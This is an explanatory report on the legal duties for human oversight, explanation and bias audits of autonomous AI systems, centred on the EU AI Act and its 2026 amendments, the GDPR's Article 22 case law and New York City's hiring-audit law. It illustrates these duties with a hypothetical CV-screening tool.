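# Legal requirements for human oversight, explanation and bias audits of autonomous AI systems

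## What are human oversight, explanation and bias-audit duties, and when are they law?

Autonomous AI systems decide or act without a person approving each step. Some reject job applicants, some set insurance prices, and some weapons can pick their own targets. Lawmakers have responded mainly with three kinds of duty. Human oversight duties require letting a competent person monitor an AI system, overrule its output or stop it. Explanation duties require telling an affected person why, or by what procedure, an automated system reached its decision. Bias-audit duties require a party named in the law to carry out or commission a test of whether a system's results differ between groups such as sexes or races.

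No single law imposes all three duties on all autonomous AI. Most of these duties depend on what a system is used for, such as hiring, credit or weapons, rather than on its autonomy. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, comes closest to imposing all three. It requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which are the categories subject to the Act's main duties and include recruitment systems. It also gives people a right to an explanation and requires developers to examine their data for bias. But it does not require an independent audit of a system's results, and it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. New York City's Local Law 144 does require an independent bias audit, but only of tools that screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion.

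In the EU law, autonomy mostly affects how much oversight a system needs. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires oversight measures to be commensurate with a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A hiring tool that acts alone therefore needs stronger supervision than one that only advises. An equally autonomous program that assembles music playlists falls outside the article because that use is not on the high-risk list.

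### One hiring system, three duties

Suppose a warehouse company receives 1,000 applications for supervisor jobs, 600 from men and 400 from women. It has bought software that scores every CV. Applicants who score below a cut-off get a rejection email within a minute, and nobody at the company reads their CVs. A recruiter sees the others in ranked order and chooses whom to call. The software makes the decision for the rejected applicants, but for the ranked ones it is a decision-support system, which means it makes a recommendation and a person decides.

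EU law divides responsibility for such a system between its provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer uses it in the course of its work. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives a nearly identical example, in which the developer of a CV-screening tool is the provider and a bank that uses the tool is the deployer.

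One of the rejected applicants ran a night shift for six years, but the software misread a date and credited her with six months. Human oversight is the duty that could undo this rejection, if someone with the authority to reverse it notices the error. Article 14 requires the provider to build and supply the system so that overseers can understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely. Overseers must also stay alert to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. Even a capable overseer could easily miss this error, because a low score for six months' experience looks normal and sits among hundreds of other low scores.

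The applicant would spot the mistake at once if someone told her what had counted against her. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's text, entitles a person in her position to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) supports such a right on the grounds that people cannot challenge an algorithm's refusal if they cannot see the reasons for it. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, had campaigned for Article 86, and its argument does not address whether the explanations people get are good enough. The explanation also comes only after the rejection and helps only those who ask for it, and Article 86 does not by itself entitle anyone to a new decision.

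Now suppose the software also marks down gaps in employment, and more women than men have them. The cut-off is cleared by 360 of the 600 men (60 per cent) and 180 of the 400 women (45 per cent). Every woman who asks may receive a true and harmless-looking explanation about a gap in her work history, and a recruiter who reviews the rejections one at a time may find each one defensible. The pattern is visible only when all the applicants are counted together. A bias audit does this, usually by calculating the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Here the ratio is 0.75.

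An audit of this kind would not find the misread date. It would also find little or no gap between men and women if a system rejected people at random, because their rejection rates would be similar, even though the system would reject many of the best candidates. A gap between groups does not show what caused it or prove that the employer broke the law.

Laws differ on who must test for bias and what they must test. New York City (2021) defines a bias audit in its code as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", which must at least test the tool's disparate impact on the sex, race and ethnicity categories that US employers report to the federal government. In the EU, *Article 10*, in the European Commission's text, requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination.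 They must then take measures against those biases. Even if a provider does this conscientiously, the warehouse company could still choose a cut-off that shuts out more women.

### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of oversight often distinguish between having a human in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody is in a position to intervene as the system acts.

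The term "in the loop" has several origins, which explains some of the confusion about it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the human is there to prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where human responses are used for further training. Someone who labels photographs for a training set is "in the loop" in the machine-learning sense but does not supervise anything.

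Weapons policy has the clearest distinctions between levels of human oversight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 distinguishes weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, weapons whose operator can monitor and halt an engagement, and weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The terms are still disputed, however. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a gap in policy because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

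For civilian systems, Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a usable test based on whether a decision would still be made without the person. If it would not, the person is in the loop. If it would, but the person could have prevented or changed it, the person is on the loop. They illustrate the difference with an older ten-step scale of automation. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. The scale treats this as one more step in machine authority, but Baum and Laux see it as a different kind of role for the human, because the computer now proceeds unless the human vetoes.

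If the warehouse company's rejection emails wait for a recruiter's click, the recruiter is in the loop. If they go out at six o'clock unless the recruiter blocks them, the recruiter is on the loop. The company actually sends them immediately, so the recruiter is out of the loop. But a recruiter picks every applicant who gets a call, so the company could advertise "a human in the loop", which would be true of the shortlist but not of the 460 rejections.

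*Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, observes that many who use the phrase "human in the loop" fail to define which loop they mean. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that where a rule exempts systems in which a human plays some part, developers have a motive to say only that a system has a human in the loop. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines used the loop terms, and the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* still lists in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command approaches as means of oversight. Article 14 uses none of these terms and instead lists what the overseer must be able to do, which is harder to satisfy just by saying that a human is in the loop.

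According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), having a human approve every decision gives the strongest control but turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, while having a human watch for exceptions depends on vigilance that fades. The same work adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. This person can supervise a very large system but learns of individual harm late. A manager at the warehouse company who reads a weekly summary might notice that women pass less often than men, but by then the night-shift supervisor would have had her rejection for days.

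### Overseeing a system and reviewing one decision

Reviewing a single rejection is different from overseeing the system that issues rejections. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), by Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, models oversight as a control loop in which overseers monitor the system, assess risks against the goals of oversight, and decide whether to intervene. They may override an output, halt the system or do nothing. In the paper's example, a radiologist overrides a wrong reading and also reports the pattern of errors to those who oversee the system as a whole. A recruiter who reinstated the night-shift supervisor would have reviewed one decision, whereas oversight would mean finding out that the software misreads a certain date format and getting the software fixed or switched off.

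Baum and Laux argue that European law contains two ideas that people confuse: human involvement in each decision and human oversight of the system. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", which they read most naturally as calling for a person to take part in each decision. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee the system. A recruiter who clicked "confirm" on all 460 rejections without opening a CV might satisfy the bare wording of Article 22 without providing any oversight. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person supervising the system ("on the loop") may protect applicants better than someone who takes a perfunctory part in each decision ("in the loop"). Their reasoning is persuasive, but it rests on definitions, and they did not measure overseers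 at work.

The AI Act separates the two jobs less sharply than Baum and Laux do. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, Article 14 forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with a possible exception for police, border, migration and asylum uses. This check is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but the article is headed "Human oversight". Baum and Laux accept that one person may have to hold both roles, but they warn that a recruiter who must clear the day's rejections is part of the process and so poorly placed to judge whether it is sound. They recommend that someone else review the overall patterns.

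### What makes a duty law

Whether the warehouse company must do any of this depends on the kind of text that contains the duty. The table lists these kinds of text roughly from most to least binding.

| Source | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States, and bodies such as the EU, that have ratified it, once it is in force | Other parties; courts, where the treaty or national law gives them the power | Each party for itself, on the treaty's terms |
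| Statute | Everyone within its scope, companies included | The agency it names, the courts, sometimes the injured person | The legislature; some courts can strike it down |
| Regulation (agency rule) | Those whom the parent statute covers | The agency and the courts | The agency, by the procedure for making rules; the legislature |
| Internal directive | The department's own staff | Superiors in the department | The department's leadership |
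| Executive memorandum or order | Government agencies; companies only where a statute already gives the executive power over them | The head of government, down the chain of command | The same office-holder or a successor |
| Technical standard | Nobody, until a law or contract adopts it | The regulator or contracting party relying on it | The standards body |
| Contract | Its parties | Its parties, in court | Its parties, by agreement or under its terms |
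| Voluntary pledge | Its signatories, in honour only | Nobody, unless a broken promise also breaks another law | Each signatory, at will |

A legal instrument can rank high and still have little effect. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories to that treaty, one ratification (by the EU on 15 May) and no date of entry into force. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so even if the treaty were in force, it would apply to the warehouse company through a statute.

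Although the AI Act is formally an EU "regulation", this report treats it as a statute because the EU's legislature passed it and it applies directly in every member state. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes how an amending law postponed the Act's high-risk rules for fields such as employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. As a result, in December 2026 a warehouse company in Europe does not yet have to provide human oversight for its applicants under Article 14, though in New York City it would already need a bias audit.

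New York City also has a clear example of an agency rule. Local Law 144 prohibits employers and employment agencies from using an automated hiring tool without an audit less than a year old, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) records that it published a draft of the detailed rules in September 2022, held a hearing in November, published a second draft in December and held another hearing in January 2023. The department could change the rule by a similar process, but only the legislature could repeal the law itself.

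Instructions inside the executive branch need no such process. A president's order overrides a department's directive, but the directive may well last longer. Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012 and has lasted through several changes of president. Donald Trump, by contrast, scrapped Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI oversight on his first day back in office, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Orders can also promote the use of AI instead of oversight. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported that the president had told the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster.

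Standards and contracts can have legal effect without being laws. A European committee, JTC 21, is writing technical standards for the AI Act, and *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025) presents the committee's work on the data requirements of Article 10. Such a standard does not bind anyone by itself, but under EU law a provider that follows an officially recognised one can be presumed to have met the matching legal requirement. A contract might require the software maker to give the warehouse company its test results, but the rejected applicant is not a party to that contract and would ordinarily have no claim under it.

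Promises have the least legal force. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to internal controls and independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a mechanism to enforce it.

Bills are outside the ranking because they bind no one. A US Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but commanders and contractors do not have to follow them until Congress enacts the text.

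## What does the EU AI Act require, and from when?

As of December 2026, hardly any of the AI Act's duties on high-risk AI systems apply yet. The requirements for human oversight and for examining data for bias, along with the deployer's duties, start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in fields such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation formally started on 2 August 2026, but there is a good argument that nobody can use it yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), whose short title is the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to set the later dates of 2027 and 2028 and came into force on 27 July 2026.

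The Act also applies to companies based outside Europe. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, it covers any provider that puts a system on the EU market, any deployer located in the EU, and companies elsewhere if the system's output is for use in the EU. A US software maker that sold the CV-scoring tool to the warehouse company would therefore be a provider under the Act. The Act doesn't cover purely military, defence or national security uses.

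### How a system becomes high-risk

*Article 6*, in the European Commission's text, provides two routes into the high-risk category, one of which is for products. An AI system is high-risk under this route if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by the EU product laws in Annex I and must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The Omnibus narrowed this route by redefining "safety component". Software that only assists the user, tunes performance or speeds up a service no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Omnibus also stopped the Act from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

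A system can also be high-risk because of how it is used. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that the Omnibus did not add any uses to the list. Most software is not high-risk on either ground. The European Commission's FAQ gives an estimate from the time of the original proposal that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements.

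Under the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification starts from the intended purpose the provider specifies for the system. The provider's sales material counts as evidence of that purpose, so a company cannot advertise a tool for screening applicants and then disclaim that use in its manual. A deployer that repurposes a general text tool to score CVs can itself become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties.

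Article 6(3) lets some Annex III systems out again. A system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The provider must also show that the system is meant for one of four kinds of work:

- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of something a person has already done;
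- spotting departures from earlier patterns of decision, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment.

This exemption never covers a system that profiles people. In EU data protection law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict performance at work. The warehouse company's software scores every applicant, so it is high-risk even if the company says a recruiter makes the final decision. A program that only converted CVs into a common layout would be much more likely to qualify for the exemption.

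The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, and no authority has to approve that decision first. The provider must document its reasoning before release, register the system in an EU database and hand over the documentation if an authority asks. The Omnibus kept the registration requirement but shortened the form. Providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for claiming the exemption, which makes doubtful claims harder for outsiders to spot.

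The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on high-risk classification, with worked examples, by 2 February 2026. It released a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2027 as the deadline for the final version, but in the Omnibus that date applies only to guidelines on how the Act interacts with product law.

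### What the provider must build for the overseer

In the European Commission's text, Article 14 requires providers to develop high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can effectively oversee them for as long as they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A provider therefore cannot sell inaccurate software and rely on an overseer to make up for it.

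The provider then chooses oversight measures to build into the system, where technically feasible, or for the deployer to carry out, or both. A recital to the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the example of built-in constraints that the system cannot override. In the CV software, a built-in measure might hold back any rejection where the program could not read a date reliably. The deployer might be instructed to reread 50 randomly chosen rejections every week. Either could have caught the night-shift supervisor's missing six years, but Article 14 doesn't require either measure.

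The provider must also supply the system so that overseers have the abilities already described, from understanding its limits to stopping it safely. The recruiter at the warehouse company would need to know that the software handles some date formats poorly, tell a weak candidate from one whose CV the software could only partly read, and be able to reverse a score or halt the system before the next batch of emails goes out.

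These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so how much a small vendor of a simple tool must do is open to dispute. The article also requires the provider to enable oversight, but not to prove that overseers resist automation bias in practice. A provider that supplies a clear warning about the bias and a working override has done much of what compliance requires, even if the recruiter never overrides anything.

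The only hard procedural rule is that two people must check each match from remote biometric identification. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the check as disproportionate. A law must provide this exception, so a police force cannot grant it to itself. But police and border agencies are the obvious users of these systems, so a few national laws could remove the check from much of the work where it seems most useful.

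### What the deployer must do

Overseers need permission to use an AI system's stop button, so *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer may organise its staff as it likes, but a temporary worker who cannot reinstate an applicant would not meet the standard. The Omnibus did not change this requirement, although it weakened a separate and less strict duty on "AI literacy". Companies now have to support their staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it.

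The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and, so far as it controls the input data, ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use. It must report serious incidents immediately. These include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so the company might have to report the software if it found that the penalty for employment gaps amounted to unlawful discrimination. But Article 26 does not expressly require it to compare the results for men and women.

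An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace, and a deployer of an Annex III system that makes or assists decisions about people must tell them it is being used. Without this notice, the night-shift supervisor might never know there was software to ask about. The deployer must keep any of the system's automatic logs it controls for at least six months, so an applicant who complains later may find that the logs have been deleted.

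Article 27 adds a duty for some deployers to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first use. It covers bodies governed by public law, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* summarises it as a duty on the first group. Deployers must describe how they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm those people could suffer, how human oversight will work and what happens if something goes wrong. A town council that bought the CV software would have to do this assessment, but the warehouse company would not, although its applicants face the same risks.

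Under the Omnibus, deployers making this assessment can refer to one they have already made under data protection law. The Omnibus also requires the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, to supply a questionnaire. These changes save some duplication but could also make the assessment more of a form-filling exercise.

### The right to an explanation

In the European Commission's text, Article 86 covers any decision that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of an Annex III system, so the decision need not be fully automated. At the warehouse company, it would protect applicants whom the software rejected and those whom a recruiter passed over because they ranked low. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree. The person judges whether the effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights is adverse, so an applicant does not have to prove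 harm before hearing the reasons.

The right does not cover critical infrastructure, or systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. EU or national law can make other exceptions. The right also does not apply where other EU law, most likely the GDPR, already provides it.

The duty to explain can also be hard to meet in practice, because it falls on the deployer, which may not know how the software it bought works. The warehouse company can explain that the software scored CVs and that applicants below the cut-off went no further. To say that six months' experience was the deciding factor, it needs a system that reports this and instructions for interpreting the reports.

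### Why the bias duty is not an audit

Article 10 in the European Commission's text requires the provider to examine a system's data for bias and identify gaps in it. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, and must take account of the setting as far as the system's purpose requires. Software developed on the CVs of office managers, for example, might not meet this requirement if the provider sold it to warehouses. If a system is not trained on data, as with a program that follows hand-written rules, these requirements apply only to the testing data.

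To check whether its system disadvantages an ethnic minority, a provider needs some way of knowing who belongs to that minority, but EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of such information. The Omnibus therefore adds Article 4a, which allows providers of high-risk systems to process "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion or health, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also secure the data, control and record access, prevent other parties from accessing it, document their reasons for using it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

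The original Act gave this permission to providers of high-risk systems. Deployers of those systems now have it too, as do providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The warehouse company could therefore test its own rejections by ethnicity if it met the conditions, but under Article 4a the wider permission creates no obligation to look for bias. Comparing men with women is simpler, since sex is not one of the special categories.

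A New York-style bias audit requires an outside auditor to compare the system's results across groups. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its own data before sale, but not to hire an outside auditor or compare results in use. The Act also sets no minimum impact ratio. The provider's technical documentation must record how it measured potentially discriminatory impacts, so a conscientious provider will have compared groups during testing. But the provider does not have to publish this documentation, and the documentation cannot show the effect of a cut-off that the warehouse company chose later.

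The conformity assessment, in which a provider demonstrates before sale that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, does not fill the gap. For most Annex III systems, the provider carries it out alone by checking its own quality management and documentation and then signing a declaration. According to a recital in the EU's amending regulation, outside assessment bodies currently have a role within Annex III only for biometric systems. Even there, a provider that has fully applied the official standards can choose to assess itself. Where an outside body does take part, it checks compliance with the Act's requirements, including Article 10, which is not the same as measuring whom a system turns down at a particular employer. The rule that keeps other parties away from sensitive data could also make it harder to voluntarily bring in an independent auditor who does not act on the provider's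 behalf.

### The dates, and the systems that escape them

The Omnibus did not change the Act's general start date. According to *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, except for the parts with their own start dates.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Penalties, governance and duties on general-purpose models |
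| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus, with its wider permission to use sensitive data against bias |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything without a date of its own, including Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 6, 10, 14, 26 and 27 for Annex III systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules for AI in Annex I products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

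Many systems will remain exempt even after the later dates. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant start date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital in the Omnibus, this test concerns the type and model. So if the provider lawfully sold one copy of the CV software in November 2027, it can still sell the same version in 2029 without additional obligations, and the same exemption covers a company that buys it then.

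How much this exemption matters depends on what counts as a significant change, since vendors revise most software often. A new scoring model would probably qualify, while a new colour scheme would not. A provider that wants to keep the exemption has a reason to avoid redesigning its system, even if a redesign would make it fairer. Public authorities get no permanent exemption, but they and their suppliers have until August 2030 to comply.

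This rule also affects whether the night-shift supervisor could demand an explanation today. The right to an explanation in Article 86 appears to have applied since August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains it. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and Article 6(2), which makes those systems high-risk, does not apply until December 2027.

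The supervisor could argue that the list in Annex III is clear enough by itself, and that a legislature which postponed three named sections of Chapter III would have named Article 86 too if it had wanted to postpone it. The company could reply that no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies. It could add that any system in use today was on the market before December 2027, so Article 111(2) exempts its deployer from the rest of the Act, apart from the banned practices. The company's reading fits the wording better. Similarly, the rules on conformity assessment were not postponed, but there are no Annex III systems for them to apply to yet. The supervisor would be unwise to count on Article 86 before December 2027, and she may not be able to rely on it after that if the software never changes significantly. She may have rights under data protection law in the meantime.

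### Fines

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for banned practices, €15 million or 3 per cent for most breaches by operators, and €7.5 million or 1 per cent for misleading information. The higher figure is the limit for large companies, and the lower is the limit for small and medium-sized ones. Except for banned practices, the Omnibus extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", which the Future of Privacy Forum describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million. If a deployer with a turnover of €100 million failed to assign a competent overseer, its maximum fine would be €3 million if it had 600 employees and €15 million if it had 900.

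The middle tier of fines covers breaches of the deployer's duties in Article 26, but not breaches of Articles 27 and 86. Member states must still set penalties for breaching those two articles, so the penalty for refusing an explanation could vary between countries. The Omnibus closed this gap only for systems that the AI Office supervises directly, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those in very large online platforms. People can complain to the national market surveillance authority, but the Act itself gives them no right to compensation.

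### Was the delay justified?

The Omnibus attributes the delay to late harmonised standards, missing guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. It argues that starting on time would have raised costs by more than the original date could justify. A harmonised standard turns a broad requirement such as "effectively overseen" into something an engineer can test. One of the awaited standards is EN 18229-1, which *Article 14 AI Act*, a guide by the consultancy ADVISORI, links to human oversight. Until such standards arrive, a provider could still comply, but with less certainty that an authority would agree.

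Member states were also late in designating their authorities, which they should have done by 2 August 2025. A Future of Privacy Forum review after the Omnibus found that only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had completed notification of their national contact points, while three more countries were awaiting a final national decision.

The Commission first proposed that the rules start after it confirmed that standards and other support were available. The latest possible start was 16 months after the original date for Annex III systems and 12 months after the original date for products. Parliament and the Council turned those deadlines into fixed start dates. Companies can now plan, and late standards no longer postpone the rules automatically, but the rules also won't start sooner if the standards are ready early.

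One objection to the delay is that it rewards governments and standards bodies for missing their deadlines, while job applicants and borrowers wait longer for protection. It also exempts more systems under Article 111(2), since any system launched in the extra 16 months can stay on sale unchanged. This gives providers of poor systems an incentive to release them before December 2027.

The official argument is convincing for Articles 10 and 14, where providers must make expensive design choices and, without technical standards, would have to guess what an authority will accept. It is weaker for deployers. The warehouse company needs no technical standard to tell applicants that software scores their CVs, or to give a recruiter the authority to reverse a rejection. Still, Article 26 could not easily have started in full on its own, because proper oversight depends partly on tools and instructions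 from the provider.

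## When does data protection law give a right to a human or to an explanation?

The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied in the EU since May 2018, predates the AI Act and already restricts serious decisions that software makes on its own. Where it permits them, it usually gives people a right to have a human review their case, and it gives them a right to an explanation if they ask for one. Both rights can be lost if a human takes a real part in the decision, so it matters how much that human has to do. The UK kept the same rules when it left the EU but loosened them in February 2026.

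### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a decision about a person is "based solely on automated processing" and has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way, according to the text in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*.

A legal effect changes someone's rights or status, as when an agency stops a benefit. The GDPR does not define a similarly significant effect, but a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The warehouse company's 460 rejection emails therefore meet all three conditions. A streaming service's choice of the next song would not have a significant enough effect to qualify.

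Article 22 of the GDPR describes a "right", but the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that it is a prohibition in principle. A company can therefore breach it even if nobody complains.

### Exceptions and safeguards

Software may decide alone only if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises the decision and also protects the person's interests, or if the person has given explicit consent.

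The warehouse company would struggle to use any of these exceptions. It is unlikely to find a law that authorises software to reject applicants for a warehouse supervisor's job. Consent counts only if people can refuse it freely, and someone who wants the job may not feel able to. The remaining exception is for decisions that are necessary for a contract. The EU's data protection authorities interpret necessity narrowly in their guidelines, but they accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to produce a shortlist. The warehouse company received 1,000 applications. Its recruiters could read them all in 50 hours, at three minutes each, so a regulator might well decide that the software saved work but wasn't necessary.

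An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must set the safeguards. Software may use special categories of data, such as health or ethnicity, in these decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, connects Article 22 with human dignity because it stops a person from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision".

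These safeguards all apply after the decision. The supervisor could write that she ran a night shift for six years, and someone with the power to reinstate her would have to consider it. The company would normally have one month to respond, or up to three if the request was complex, and it could fill the job in the meantime. If no exception applied, though, the rejection would have been unlawful from the start. The GDPR, unlike the AI Act, would then let her claim compensation for any damage she could prove. A regulator could also fine the company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

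### When a score is already a decision

Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. According to *SCHUFA case*, a summary by the law firm TLT, a German bank refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, because of her SCHUFA score. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the information it held about her and to delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the banks, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

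Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she took the authority to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

In its judgment of 7 December 2023, the CJEU held that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it would not know how the agency had calculated it.

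Credit scores can still be lawful after the ruling. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had determined the refusal and whether one of the exceptions applied. The CJEU seriously doubted that the German law on scoring could supply such an exception.

MediaLaws also points out that the legal status of a score now depends mainly on how lenders behave. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that refuses nearly everyone below 90, but only as evidence at a bank that reads the whole application. The agency may not know how each bank uses its scores. The court did not say how strong the reliance must be, so it is unclear whether a score counts as a decision when a lender refuses, say, 70 per cent of low scorers.

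The judgment could also help the applicants whom the warehouse company's software ranked but did not reject. If the recruiter calls only the top 40, a low rank has much the same effect as a rejection email, even though a person chose whom to phone. The software maker is less likely than SCHUFA to be responsible, because SCHUFA ran its own scoring business, while a maker of recruitment software often handles applicants' data on the employer's behalf. The employer then has the main duties.

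### What the explanation must contain

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person can ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about them. The answer must include "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and likely consequences of the processing. This duty applies "at least" to decisions covered by Article 22. Other parts of the GDPR require organisations to give people the same kind of information without being asked, when they collect the data or soon afterwards.

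For years it was unclear what "meaningful information" meant. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* describes the case that largely settled the question. An Austrian phone company refused CK a €10-a-month contract because the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk using an automated check. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to explain the logic of the check or at least give sufficient reasons why it could not. CK still did not get a proper explanation. The city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and a second court, unsure what Dun & Bradstreet had to do, referred the question to the CJEU.

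*Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024) advised the court that CK should receive enough information to check its accuracy and to see a consistent link between the method and her result. The Advocate General did not think she needed the algorithm.

On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because CK could not be expected to understand them. The court suggested it might be enough to tell a person how far different data about them would have changed the result.

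This would suit the night-shift supervisor well. The company might tell her that the software had credited her with six months' experience and that she would have cleared the cut-off with two years. A statement that the software "considers experience, education and skills" would probably not be enough, since it would be equally true of every applicant. The GDPR also entitles her to get a copy of her data and have anything inaccurate corrected, so she could find the error even if the explanation was poor.

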